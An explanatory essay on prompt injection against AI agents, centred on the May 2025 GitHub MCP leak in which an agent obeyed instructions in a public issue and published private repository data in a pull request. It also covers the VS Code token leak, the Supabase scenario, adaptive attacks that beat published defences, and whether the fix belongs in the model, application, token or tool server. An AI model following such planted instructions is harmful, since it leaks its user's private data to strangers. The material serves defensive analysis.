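# Where to fix data leaks from AI agents: the agent, its permissions or the tool server

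## How an agent leaks data through tools it is allowed to use

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Its tools may let it search a mailbox, edit code or post a reply on a website. Some tools reach private data, and some write to places that other people can read. If the agent also reads text by strangers, one of them can plant instructions there, and the model may follow them using the access its user gave it. The agent can then make private data public without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server. Security researchers call this exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it.

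In May 2025, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by the Zurich security firm Invariant Labs, described how an agent published private data through the program that the code-hosting site GitHub offers for connecting agents to the site. The firm argued that GitHub could not fix this alone and that the agent system needed to be fixed. Critics disagreed, sometimes scornfully. Some wanted users to give their agents narrower permissions, while others thought GitHub's program should intervene before a dangerous action. These proposals concern different pieces of software, controlled by different people.

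### The parts, and one ordinary request

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or a web page by itself. The agent application does that for it. This program runs the model, holds the conversation and passes on the tool calls in the model's output. Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor are agent applications. Technical documents also call them hosts, clients or harnesses.

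The service is at the far end and holds the data. GitHub, for example, is a service where programmers keep code in repositories (project folders with a full history) and other people post issues to report bugs or make requests. The tool server is a program between the application and the service. It gives the agent a list of tools and translates each tool call into a request that the service accepts.

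The service requires a credential for access to private data. For agents this is often a token, which works much like a password but also limits what its holder can do. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds. A classic token gives access to every repository in the user's personal account and in any organisation the user can access. A fine-grained token gives access to a single owner's resources, and the user can limit it further to specific repositories and actions. Neither kind allows more than the user's own access does.

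The last term is the context, which is all the text the model reads at once. It includes the application's standing instructions, the user's messages and the results of earlier tool calls.

Many applications and tool servers connect through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and the latest version dates from 28 July 2026. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the agent application opens a separate connection to each tool server and keeps the full conversation. Each server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Anything that passes between servers goes through the application, which is also responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. The standard leaves open how the application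 does this, because it covers the exchange of context and, according to its documentation, does not dictate how applications use their models or manage what they receive.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, written by one of the company's security researchers, describes how VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, handles an ordinary request when the GitHub tool server is connected. The user asks what is in issue 19 of a small test repository. VS Code sends the model the question along with relevant files from the open project, some information about the user, and the definitions of all the available tools. The model replies with a call to a tool named get_issue. VS Code passes the call to the tool server, which fetches the issue from GitHub and returns its text. VS Code appends that text to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model may then answer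 the user or call another tool, in which case the process repeats.

The tool server holds the token and attaches it to requests, so the model can use the token without reading it. The text from the issue arrives in the same context as the user's question. VS Code labels each message by origin (system, user, model or tool) when it sends the conversation, but the researcher writes that the backend then combines all the messages into a single text prompt for the model.

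### Instructions in the wrong place

Prompt injection exploits that single text. The term dates from 2022 and at first mostly described people typing trick instructions into a chatbot they were using themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that the system is likely to read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker never needs access to the victim's computer or account.

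The demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues included attacks on Bing Chat, then a new product built on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the model read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on the page, invisible to the user, would steer it. They also classified the ways to deliver an injection, which include leaving it where a search will find it, sending it by email, and tricking users into pasting it in themselves. They thought future systems could be open to an attack in which an assistant reads a poisoned email, looks up personal data and emails the data out. Two years later, Invariant Labs carried out very nearly the same attack, with a GitHub issue in place of the poisoned email and a public post in place of the outgoing email.

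Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, the older attack programmers tend to compare it to. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it. Language models have no such separation, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in one telling the model to approve the application. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the CV as data or by training the model to give their own instructions priority,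 but neither makes it impossible. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing ever will. That prediction is his own judgement and could prove wrong, but it is based on the fact that current models have no boundary between instructions and data.

GitHub's researcher found that models often ignored a malicious issue at first, so an attacker had to make its instructions more convincing. It helped to add a condition that happened to be true, such as one about today's date, or to imitate the wording of the application's own instructions. The researcher could use these techniques to mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained against these attacks, but the researcher could still trick it reliably.

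### The GitHub case of 26 May 2025

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs staged their attack on demonstration repositories as a proof of concept. The target account, ukend0464, had a public repository, pacman, with a simple version of the arcade game, and several private repositories with personal projects and sensitive information about the account's owner. The owner had connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official tool server.

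The attack began with an issue on a public repository, where anyone with a GitHub account can normally post one. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, reproduces its text in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The text contains no code. Its writer calls the project amazing but complains that the project's author does not get enough recognition. The writer suggests that somebody read the README file, the introductory page, of all the author's repositories, add a chapter about the author to this repository's README, and list every other repository the author is working on. The writer also states, "The author does not care about privacy!"

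Then the owner asked the agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in the public repository. This request was the owner's only part in the leak. The agent fetched the issues and read the planted one. It then called the tools that read the private repositories, which brought their contents into its context. It submitted what it had found to the pacman repository as a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's files.

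A pull request on a public repository is public, so the leak did not require the owner to accept the change. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the private information never reached the README file itself. Anyone could already read it in the pull request, which included the owner's salary, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star.

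Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, though Invariant Labs observed that many people switch to "Always Allow" and stop looking. Apart from that, the attack required no carelessness with software and no faulty program. It used GitHub's own tools as GitHub had built them to work, unlike tool poisoning, an earlier type of attack on MCP in which the attacker tampers with a tool. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* likewise concluded that everything was working as designed. The user had asked for the issues, and the credential covered both reading private data and writing publicly, so the harm came only from the sequence of steps. Invariant Labs named such a sequence a toxic agent flow, and Willison saw it as an example of what he calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send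 data out in one agent.

In the same month, GitHub's own researcher found a leak caused by a bug in VS Code, whereas nobody identified a comparable bug in the Invariant case. The instructions were again in a GitHub issue. They told the model to read the user's GitHub token from a local file and then open a web address with the token written into it. VS Code was supposed to ask the user before contacting any site outside a trusted list, but its check wrongly accepted an outside address because ".github.com" appeared further along in it. GPT-4o followed the instructions, and the token was sent without the user being asked. The developers fixed this by separating the tool from the trusted list and making VS Code ask before it opens any new address.

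Invariant Labs opens and closes its post by announcing a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's MCP integration. In between, however, it says the flaw is not in the tool server's code and calls it "a fundamental architectural issue that must be addressed at the agent system level". The argument started over its conclusion that "GitHub alone cannot resolve this vulnerability through server-side patches."

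The firm also claimed that the attack affects any agent that uses GitHub's tool server, whatever the model or application. However, it demonstrated only one successful attack, on one model in one application, and the post does not report how often the attack worked. The firm based its general claim on reasoning about how agents are built rather than on a test across many systems. That reasoning may well be sound, and the researcher at GitHub got similar behaviour from several other models.

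Invariant Labs made two recommendations. The first was to enforce rules on the flow of data by giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and having software check its tool calls while it runs. The sample rule in the post stops an agent from accessing more than one repository per session. The second was to monitor the traffic between agents and tool servers continuously for signs of an attack. The firm offered a product for each, Guardrails for the rules and MCP-scan for the monitoring, and the post ends with an invitation to become a customer. DevClass remarked on the promotion and added that such tools are not a complete fix either. The firm's commercial interest does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the argument closely. Even if GitHub cannot patch the problem alone, it takes separate evidence to show that the fix belongs at the level where Invariant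 Labs sells its products.

### Why every check passed

Computer security specialists call this kind of problem a "confused deputy", a term from Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

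Hardy could not find a faulty line in the program. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the permission. Making the compiler refuse to overwrite a file named BILL would not have protected the directory's other sensitive files, or any added later. He decided the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the person who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. He called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

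An agent fits the description well. It acts with its user's authority and takes in text from people who have none. One commenter in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a discussion of the Invariant post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, made the connection and proposed the traditional remedy of letting a program do only what its user may do. This would have changed nothing in the GitHub case, because the account's owner was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the agent did no more than that. Whoever wrote the issue lacked that authority, but no request that reached GitHub showed that person's involvement.

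Hardy proposed a stricter remedy. He wanted programs to work with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also grant permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler can't write to any other file on that user's behalf. Similarly, a user who asks an agent about the issues in pacman would give it access only to pacman. The agent's attempt to read the private repositories would then fail, however well the injection had worked. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what access each task requires.

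David C borrows Hardy's term but is more pessimistic about language models. He argues that designers can repair a classical confused deputy by making the program keep its two authorities apart, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" and can't be made safe by repair. He concludes that designers should assume an attacker will sometimes succeed in steering the model, and put their effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do when that happens.

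### Five places for a fix

A remedy for this kind of leak can sit in any of five places.

| Place | Who controls it | What a fix there changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trains it | How often the model follows instructions that it finds in tool results |
| Agent application | Its developer, and the user through the settings | Which tool calls go through, in what order, and after what questions to the user |
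| Credential | The user, sometimes the user's organisation | Which data and actions are within the agent's reach at all |
| Tool server | Its developer, and whoever runs the copy in use | Which text comes back to the agent and which requests go out |
| Service | The company that operates it | What a request with a given credential can achieve |

Invariant Labs used its choice of model to argue against relying on the first of these. The firm described Claude 4 Opus, then new, as highly aligned and secure, yet a rather simple injection still worked. The change to VS Code, which now asks before opening an unfamiliar address, is a fix in the agent application. Invariant Labs' own products are a little harder to place. MCP-scan can run as a proxy, a relay between the application and the tool server, and the firm advertised that customers could use it without modifying their existing agents. Such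 a relay fits best with the agent application, because the person who runs the agent installs it and it can compare one tool call with the next.

In December 2025, GitHub introduced a fix in the tool server called lockdown mode, which withholds text written by outside contributors on public repositories (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's service already checks every request against the credential. Organisation owners can also restrict the use of classic tokens, or require their approval for each fine-grained token before it can access the organisation's private resources.

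People who read about the same attack in May 2025 put the fix in different rows of this table. Flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* argued that limiting the token to the repositories the agent needs would be enough to stop the attack. A Hacker News commenter chose the tool server, which holds the token and handles every request to GitHub, so it could ask the user for confirmation whenever the model tries to write to a public repository. Replying to critics in the same thread, Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad token permissions were one of the problems, but said that people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. He proposed restricting at runtime what the agent may do with the token it has.

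It is unclear which of these rows Invariant's phrase "server-side patches" rules out. GitHub both publishes the tool server and operates the service, so "server-side" could refer to either. According to a GitHub tutorial, users can run the tool server on their own computer and manage the token themselves, or they can connect to a copy that GitHub hosts and updates, where they sign in once and permissions are handled for them. GitHub can patch the hosted copy overnight, but a patch to a local copy has no effect until the user installs it.

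The credential is even more awkward, because the user chooses its limits but others enforce them. GitHub's instructions for creating a token tell the user to select the smallest set of repositories and permissions needed, and the GitHub tool server's documentation recommends separate tokens for separate projects, but the user can ignore this advice. Enforcement depends on the type of token (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, the server shows the agent all its tools, including those the token does not cover, and GitHub's API refuses requests that exceed the token's permissions. With a classic token, the server does some of the enforcement itself by hiding the tools for which the token has no permission.

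Suppose the owner of ukend0464 had connected the agent with a fine-grained token for pacman alone. The planted issue would still have reached the model, since every such token can read all public repositories on GitHub, and the model might still have followed its instructions. But GitHub's servers would have rejected the request to read a private repository. This defence is server-side in that GitHub enforces it, and it already existed when Invariant Labs published, but only the user could choose to limit the token. Read strictly, the firm's sentence is still correct, because the defence involves no patch and GitHub does not act alone. It does not follow that nothing on the server's side can stop the leak.

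Lockdown mode divides the work similarly. The tool server does the filtering, but in the hosted version it starts only after the user adds a line to the connection settings.

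## The argument that no tool server can close the leak

Invariant Labs gave only a short reason for saying that GitHub could not fix the leak alone, which was that the flaw lay in the architecture. Other people filled in the reasoning over the next few weeks, many of them while discussing a similar leak from a database. Set out in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
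2. A tool server receives only authorised calls, and it cannot know whether the user wanted them.
3. The leak arises from a combination of calls, often spread across several servers.
4. Therefore no change to one server removes the leak.

The conclusion is right about agents in general. It goes too far for some individual leaks, including the one that started the dispute.

### Premise 1: models cannot reliably tell instructions from data

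The user's request and a GitHub issue reach the model in a single text, as they did in VS Code. The marks that show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins are also tokens in that text. During training, the model learns to give more weight to what follows some marks than to what follows others. Nothing outside the model enforces this weighting, so a persuasive passage in a tool result can overcome it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that all the text gets "glued together" and concludes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

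*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) followed injected text through 950 agent runs with five models by tracking a unique string. The string reached the model's context in every run, and the models differed only in what happened next. Claude dropped the injected instructions in all 164 runs where it had to summarise material into its memory, while GPT-4o-mini passed them on 53% of the time. The attack on DeepSeek always worked through the stream of tool results and never through the agent's memory.

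*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a Hacker News thread from July 2025 about the tool server of Supabase, a company that hosts databases, includes an argument about whether designers could restore the missing boundary between instructions and data. One participant compared agents to old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so that people could operate the network by whistling. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Another participant replied that a system built to understand ordinary language can't have two channels, because ordinary language has only one. A good typist who is copying out a page and finds a note on it that people are lying injured in a laboratory will stop typing and call for help, and so act on an instruction in the data. Agents need some of this flexibility too, since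 an agent asked to fix the bug in issue 19 has to act on what a stranger wrote.

Developers have tried many ways to compensate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, describes attacks on twelve recent defences. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The paper argues that the original tests were too easy because they typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or an automatic attack designed with no particular defence in mind. A real attacker can study the defence first and then keep adjusting.

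For each defence, the team chose the attack it expected to work best. In the automatic attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the scores to produce the next batch. One version used a language model to rewrite the most promising texts, and another used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

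Two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's rules. The other ten apply to prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The search beat it 76% of the time, and 95% of the time once the attacking program had details of how MELON works.

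Four of the defences were detectors, which screen text before or after the model handles it. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. One successful text reads like an office memo about a new company policy that requires staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. A detector strict enough to stop that text would also stop many genuine memos. Invariant Labs also reported that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its planted GitHub issue. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

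These attackers had ample computing power, and in the detector tests their program received the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger posting an issue on GitHub lacks these advantages, but can install the same application and practise on it in private. In a subset of scenarios where the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, the human attackers, who had little information, collectively succeeded every time.

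The same paper hints at how models might improve. In earlier work on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training kept generating new attacks against them as they learned, and then only to the kinds of attack it had generated. OpenAI now does something similar with language models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns alongside a set of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting and still finishing their task. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

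Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, suggest that training has helped a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports results on an attack set compiled by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a smaller Gray Swan set in July, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the comparison. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

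| Model | Size of attack set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because both companies tested it, and its two scores differ by seven points. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5. The improvement within each company's results is easier to trust. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor. In OpenAI's own tests, where GPT-Red is the attacker, Astra's resistance was 99.79% per query, up from 96.23% for the previous model, which cuts failures to about an eighteenth. But OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the test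 may overstate its resistance. In another test, Astra found a message board that contained instructions to disclose private information, among other things, and never followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time.

All the figures in the table come from fixed collections of attacks, a kind of test that Nasr and colleagues distrust. Opus 4.8 failed against 0.5% of single attempts on the fixed set, but an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, according to VentureBeat. The two tests used different tasks, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap. The setting can change the result even more. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

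Opus 5's most impressive result is in web browsing, where agents had been easy to attack. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards. With safeguards that screen what the model reads and check risky actions before they happen, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a possible solution, but 129 scenarios is a small sample. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none succeed in 129. The safeguards are also part of the agent application, so the result is better evidence for fixing the application than for relying on the model.

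Gray Swan has since published its own tracker and says that it pays for the work and controls the findings. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models came close behind. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, 94.3% of the time. The best models of 2026 weaken the first premise considerably, although a 2% attack success rate still falls short of reliability. But GitHub does not choose which model connects to its server, and the operator of a server that accepts any agent also has to expect a model that fails 94% of the time.

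### Premise 2: the server cannot know what the user wanted

One participant in the July 2025 thread applied the idea of the confused deputy to tool servers. This person argued that a server can't detect when a third party's text has misled the agent, because the agent's calls carry the user's authority either way.

This leak shows why the usual safeguards don't help. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis, in which a developer asks the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent uses a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules about which rows of a table each user may read. Customers write the tickets, so any customer could put instructions in one. Some people in the thread wanted ordinary authorisation code between the agent and the database, of the kind used for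 websites. It would have made as little difference here as in the GitHub case, because the developer was allowed to read everything.

Another participant in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* thought it odd to expect the tool server to act as the security boundary at all. This person proposed having one model context read the tickets and another query the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. That would put the fix in the agent application, where Invariant Labs also wanted it.

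But the premise understates how much information a server has. GitHub records who wrote every issue, whether that person belongs to the project, and whether each repository is public or private. In the leak from the account ukend0464, the tool server handled every step. By the last step, which had a public destination, it had already passed along an outsider's text and private data. That sequence could be recognized as dangerous without access to the conversation.

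GitHub could also apply Invariant Labs' own sample rule in its tool server, provided that the server can tell which calls belong to one session. The rule compares two tool calls and raises a violation if they name different repositories or different owners. The server receives those names as arguments of the calls. The rule doesn't depend on what the user asked for, which is the information the server is supposed to lack.

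The missing information is the user's request, which the Model Context Protocol withholds from the server by design. Suppose the owner had asked the agent to read the open issues and then announce a private project on the public page. The agent might have made the same calls in the same order, and a server that blocks that sequence would have blocked this request too. So the second premise, that the server can't separate wanted transfers from unwanted ones, is true as written. But the server can still stop the unwanted ones by refusing both. This disrupts little work if users rarely move private material into public places, and a lot if they do it every day.

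An agent application has more information than a tool server because it has the user's request, but that isn't enough to support the argument. In the GitHub case, the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, which doesn't rule out reading other repositories or opening a pull request. Someone or something still has to work out what the user would have objected to, and if a language model does that while reading the same poisoned text, the first premise applies to it too.

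### Premise 3: the leak needs a combination of calls

An agent is at risk of leaking data when it combines what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. One tool often supplies more than one of these. A mailbox, for example, holds private messages, and anyone can put instructions into it by sending an email. The way to send data out can also be easy to miss. An agent that can load images from the web can put private data into the address of an image on an attacker's server, which receives the data when the agent requests the image.

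By June 2025, Willison could list leaks of this kind in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They could do this because each controlled its own product. But users who connect tools from several suppliers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages, build a combination that no supplier controls. Willison sees nothing the suppliers can do to protect these users, and he advises them to avoid combining the three ingredients.

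Whether a single server can break the combination depends on where the combination's parts are. Three versions of the GitHub leak help check this. Each involves a secret in a private repository, and two add a mail server, a tool server that lets the agent read and send email.

| Test leak | The injection arrives in | The secret lies in | The data leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A public issue, through the GitHub server | A private repository, through the GitHub server | A public pull request, through the GitHub server |
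| B | A public issue, through the GitHub server | A private repository, through the GitHub server | An email, through the mail server |
| C | An email, through the mail server | A private repository, through the GitHub server | A public pull request, through the GitHub server |

Leak A, which Invariant Labs demonstrated, requires several calls, but they all pass through one server, which can interrupt them at three points. It can withhold the outsider's issue, refuse to read private repositories after delivering such an issue, or refuse to write in public after reading something private. The third premise is therefore weakest for leak A. The Supabase leak is similar, since Willison notes that General Analysis found all three ingredients in one server. So the two cases that people argued about most in the summer of 2025 were poor examples of a leak that spans several servers.

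In leak B, GitHub's server delivers the issue and the private data, but the data then leaves by email, so a rule against public writing would not stop the leak. GitHub's server could still withhold outsiders' issues, or refuse private reads after delivering one, but it would have to act before anything had visibly gone wrong. The mail server has less information, because it receives a request to send an email from the user's account and nothing in the request shows that the text came from a private repository.

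No filter on GitHub issues can stop Leak C, because the attacker's text arrives by email and never passes through GitHub. GitHub's server could refuse a public write that follows a private read, but with no sign of an attack, it would have to treat every such transfer as suspect, including those the user asked for. The mail server could in principle withhold email from strangers, but that would make it useless to many people.

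The parts of a leak can be spread even more widely. In the VS Code leak that GitHub's researcher found, the GitHub server supplied only the issue. It had no record of the local file that held the secret or the web request that sent the secret out.

The third premise leaves out that if a leak needs three ingredients, removing any one of them stops it. A server can remove any ingredient it supplies, but it can't prevent the agent from getting a replacement elsewhere. For example, GitHub could withhold every issue written by a stranger, and the user could then connect a tool that reads web pages written by strangers.

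The conclusion conflates two claims. The first, that no change to a server can stop a particular leak, is wrong for leak A and right for leaks B and C only if the users of GitHub's server won't accept rather blunt restrictions. The second, that no change to a server can make an agent safe from leaks in general, is right for anyone who connects more than a few tools. Invariant Labs wrote of "this vulnerability" after demonstrating leak A, but its description of a fundamental architectural issue fits the second claim much better.

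Even the general claim assumes, without saying so, that the server has to stay useful. A GitHub server with no access to private repositories would stop all three test leaks, but nobody would call that a fix, because reading private code is much of what the server is for. The participant who made the deputy argument recognised this and held that the risk and the useful feature are the same thing. People give an agent broad access so that they don't have to approve every step. It would be fairer to conclude that no change to one server makes the agent safe while leaving it as useful as before.

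### Closing the leak and making it rarer

Suppose that a server can't close a leak but can stop most attempts. Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in the security of web applications 95% is a failing grade. The arithmetic shows why. If a filter stops each attempt with a probability of 0.95, and the attempts are independent of one another, it stops all of 20 attempts with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one gets through is

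1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. An attacker passes the halfway mark at the fourteenth attempt. A filter that stops 99% of attempts would bring the figure for 20 attempts down to about 18%, and one that stops 99.8% would bring it down to about 4%.

An attempt that gets past the filter causes a leak only if the model follows the instructions. If the filter lets 5% of attempts through and the model follows such instructions 2% of the time, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, again assuming independence. That reduction is worth having, especially against an attacker who gets one chance. Someone who posts an issue on a small project may wait weeks for an agent to read it, and posting twenty strange issues in a row would probably attract attention. An attacker who can plant the same text in thousands of projects is much better placed, because only a few of the agents that read it need to follow the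 instructions.

Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that can overstate or understate the risk. If the filter always treats the same text the same way, sending it 20 times is no better than sending it once. Agents also differ. If half of them let 10% of attempts through and the other half let none through, the average is still 5%, but 20 attempts on each agent would succeed at least once against only 44% of them.

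Measurements on real models show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The gap may be partly because nearly every attack failed in some scenarios. The 64% in the example is therefore probably too high for an attacker who picks texts from a list without learning from the failures.

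The estimate may be far too low for an attacker who learns, because the 5% could rise as the attacker adapts, as it did with the defences that let through about 1% of fixed attacks and more than 95% of adapted ones. Stacking filters also helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests, because a text that gets past one filter by resembling an ordinary office memo may well get past the next. Nasr and colleagues kept getting through when they combined several detectors.

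This arithmetic doesn't apply to a rule that ignores the wording of the text. A server that withholds every issue written by an outsider checks only the author, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the text or trying again. Such a rule fails instead when the attacker's text reaches the model by a route the rule doesn't cover.

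## What a tool server can block and what it lets through

Since the leak of May 2025, GitHub has given its tool server filters that examine text and a lockdown mode that checks only who wrote it. Supabase instead attached warnings to the data its server returns.

### Credentials on the way out

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the tool calls that agents send through the hosted copy of its tool server. The scan checks calls involving public repositories for tokens, keys and other credentials. If an agent tries to post a comment containing an access key, the server rejects the call and returns an explanation the agent can use and a link for letting the text through anyway. According to GitHub's current documentation, the protection also covers private repositories that have GitHub Advanced Security, an additional set of security features. The protection is on by default, whatever the repository's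 own settings.

Scanning for credentials is sensible because a stolen one can let an attacker into other systems, and many have a fixed format that software can recognise. Most private information has no such format, so the scan would have let through the personal details in the pull request of May 2025. GitHub acknowledged in its announcement that the feature won't stop leaks of other kinds of data, or leaks through channels it does not scan. In the VS Code leak, for example, the stolen token never passed through the tool server.

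A disguised credential might also get through. An attacker could use an injection to have the model write a key backwards or split it across two comments, and the announcement doesn't mention such tricks.

A newer feature with a similar name lets an agent check code for secrets before submitting it. GitHub (2026) previewed it in March and made it generally available in May, but it works only in repositories with GitHub Secret Protection. The check runs only if the agent calls it, usually because the user has asked. This helps a developer who has left a password in the code by accident, but an agent following an attacker's instructions has no reason to run the check.

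### Hidden text on the way in

In December 2025, GitHub turned on a filter for the text its tool server returns to agents. People who open an issue on the website see a formatted version, but the model receives the source text, where an attacker can hide instructions in invisible characters, HTML tag attributes, or parts of a code block that the website doesn't display. The server now removes this hidden text from issues and pull requests before passing them on. In GitHub's example, a code block appears to contain only a line that prints "Hello, world!", but its source also contains an instruction to list the user's private repositories. The filter deletes that instruction.

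With the filter on, the model and a human reader get much the same text, so an attacker can no longer hide instructions from a maintainer who reads each issue before giving it to an agent. But many people use an agent so that they don't have to read every issue first. The issue planted in the pacman repository also had no hidden text, so the filter would have passed it on unchanged.

### Text by outsiders

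Lockdown mode, which GitHub introduced at the same time, filters content by whether its author has push access, the right to change a repository's code directly. When an agent requests an issue or pull request by someone without push access, the server returns an error. When it requests the comments or reviews, the server returns only those by people with push access. If the owner had been able to switch lockdown mode on in May 2025, it would have withheld the pacman issue and probably stopped the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

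Lockdown mode may not cover every route. GitHub's June 2026 documentation for the server lists seven operations that the mode affects, all of which read a particular issue or pull request or the material attached to it. The tools for listing issues, searching them and reading files are not included. The list may be incomplete, since the check applies to the author of "each item" according to the same documentation. If it is complete, an outsider's text could still reach the model in a list of issues or in search results.

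The rule also depends on which repository the text appears in. Attackers have push access to their own repositories, so they count as trusted authors there. For example, if a user asks an agent to look through the issues of an unfamiliar library before installing it, and the library's owner is an attacker, lockdown mode would not withhold the owner's text.

To apply the rule, the server has to look up each author's permissions. It originally did this by requesting the repository's list of collaborators, which only a token with write or administrator access could obtain. Other tokens got an empty list and no error message, so the server treated every author as an outsider and blocked everything. In April 2026, project developer kerobbi (2026) proposed in *Fix lockdown mode permission check* that the server look up one author at a time, and expected this to work with any valid token. The change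 also added GitHub's automation account to a list of trusted bots. That could let an outsider's words through, because a project's automation might copy them into a comment under the bot's name.

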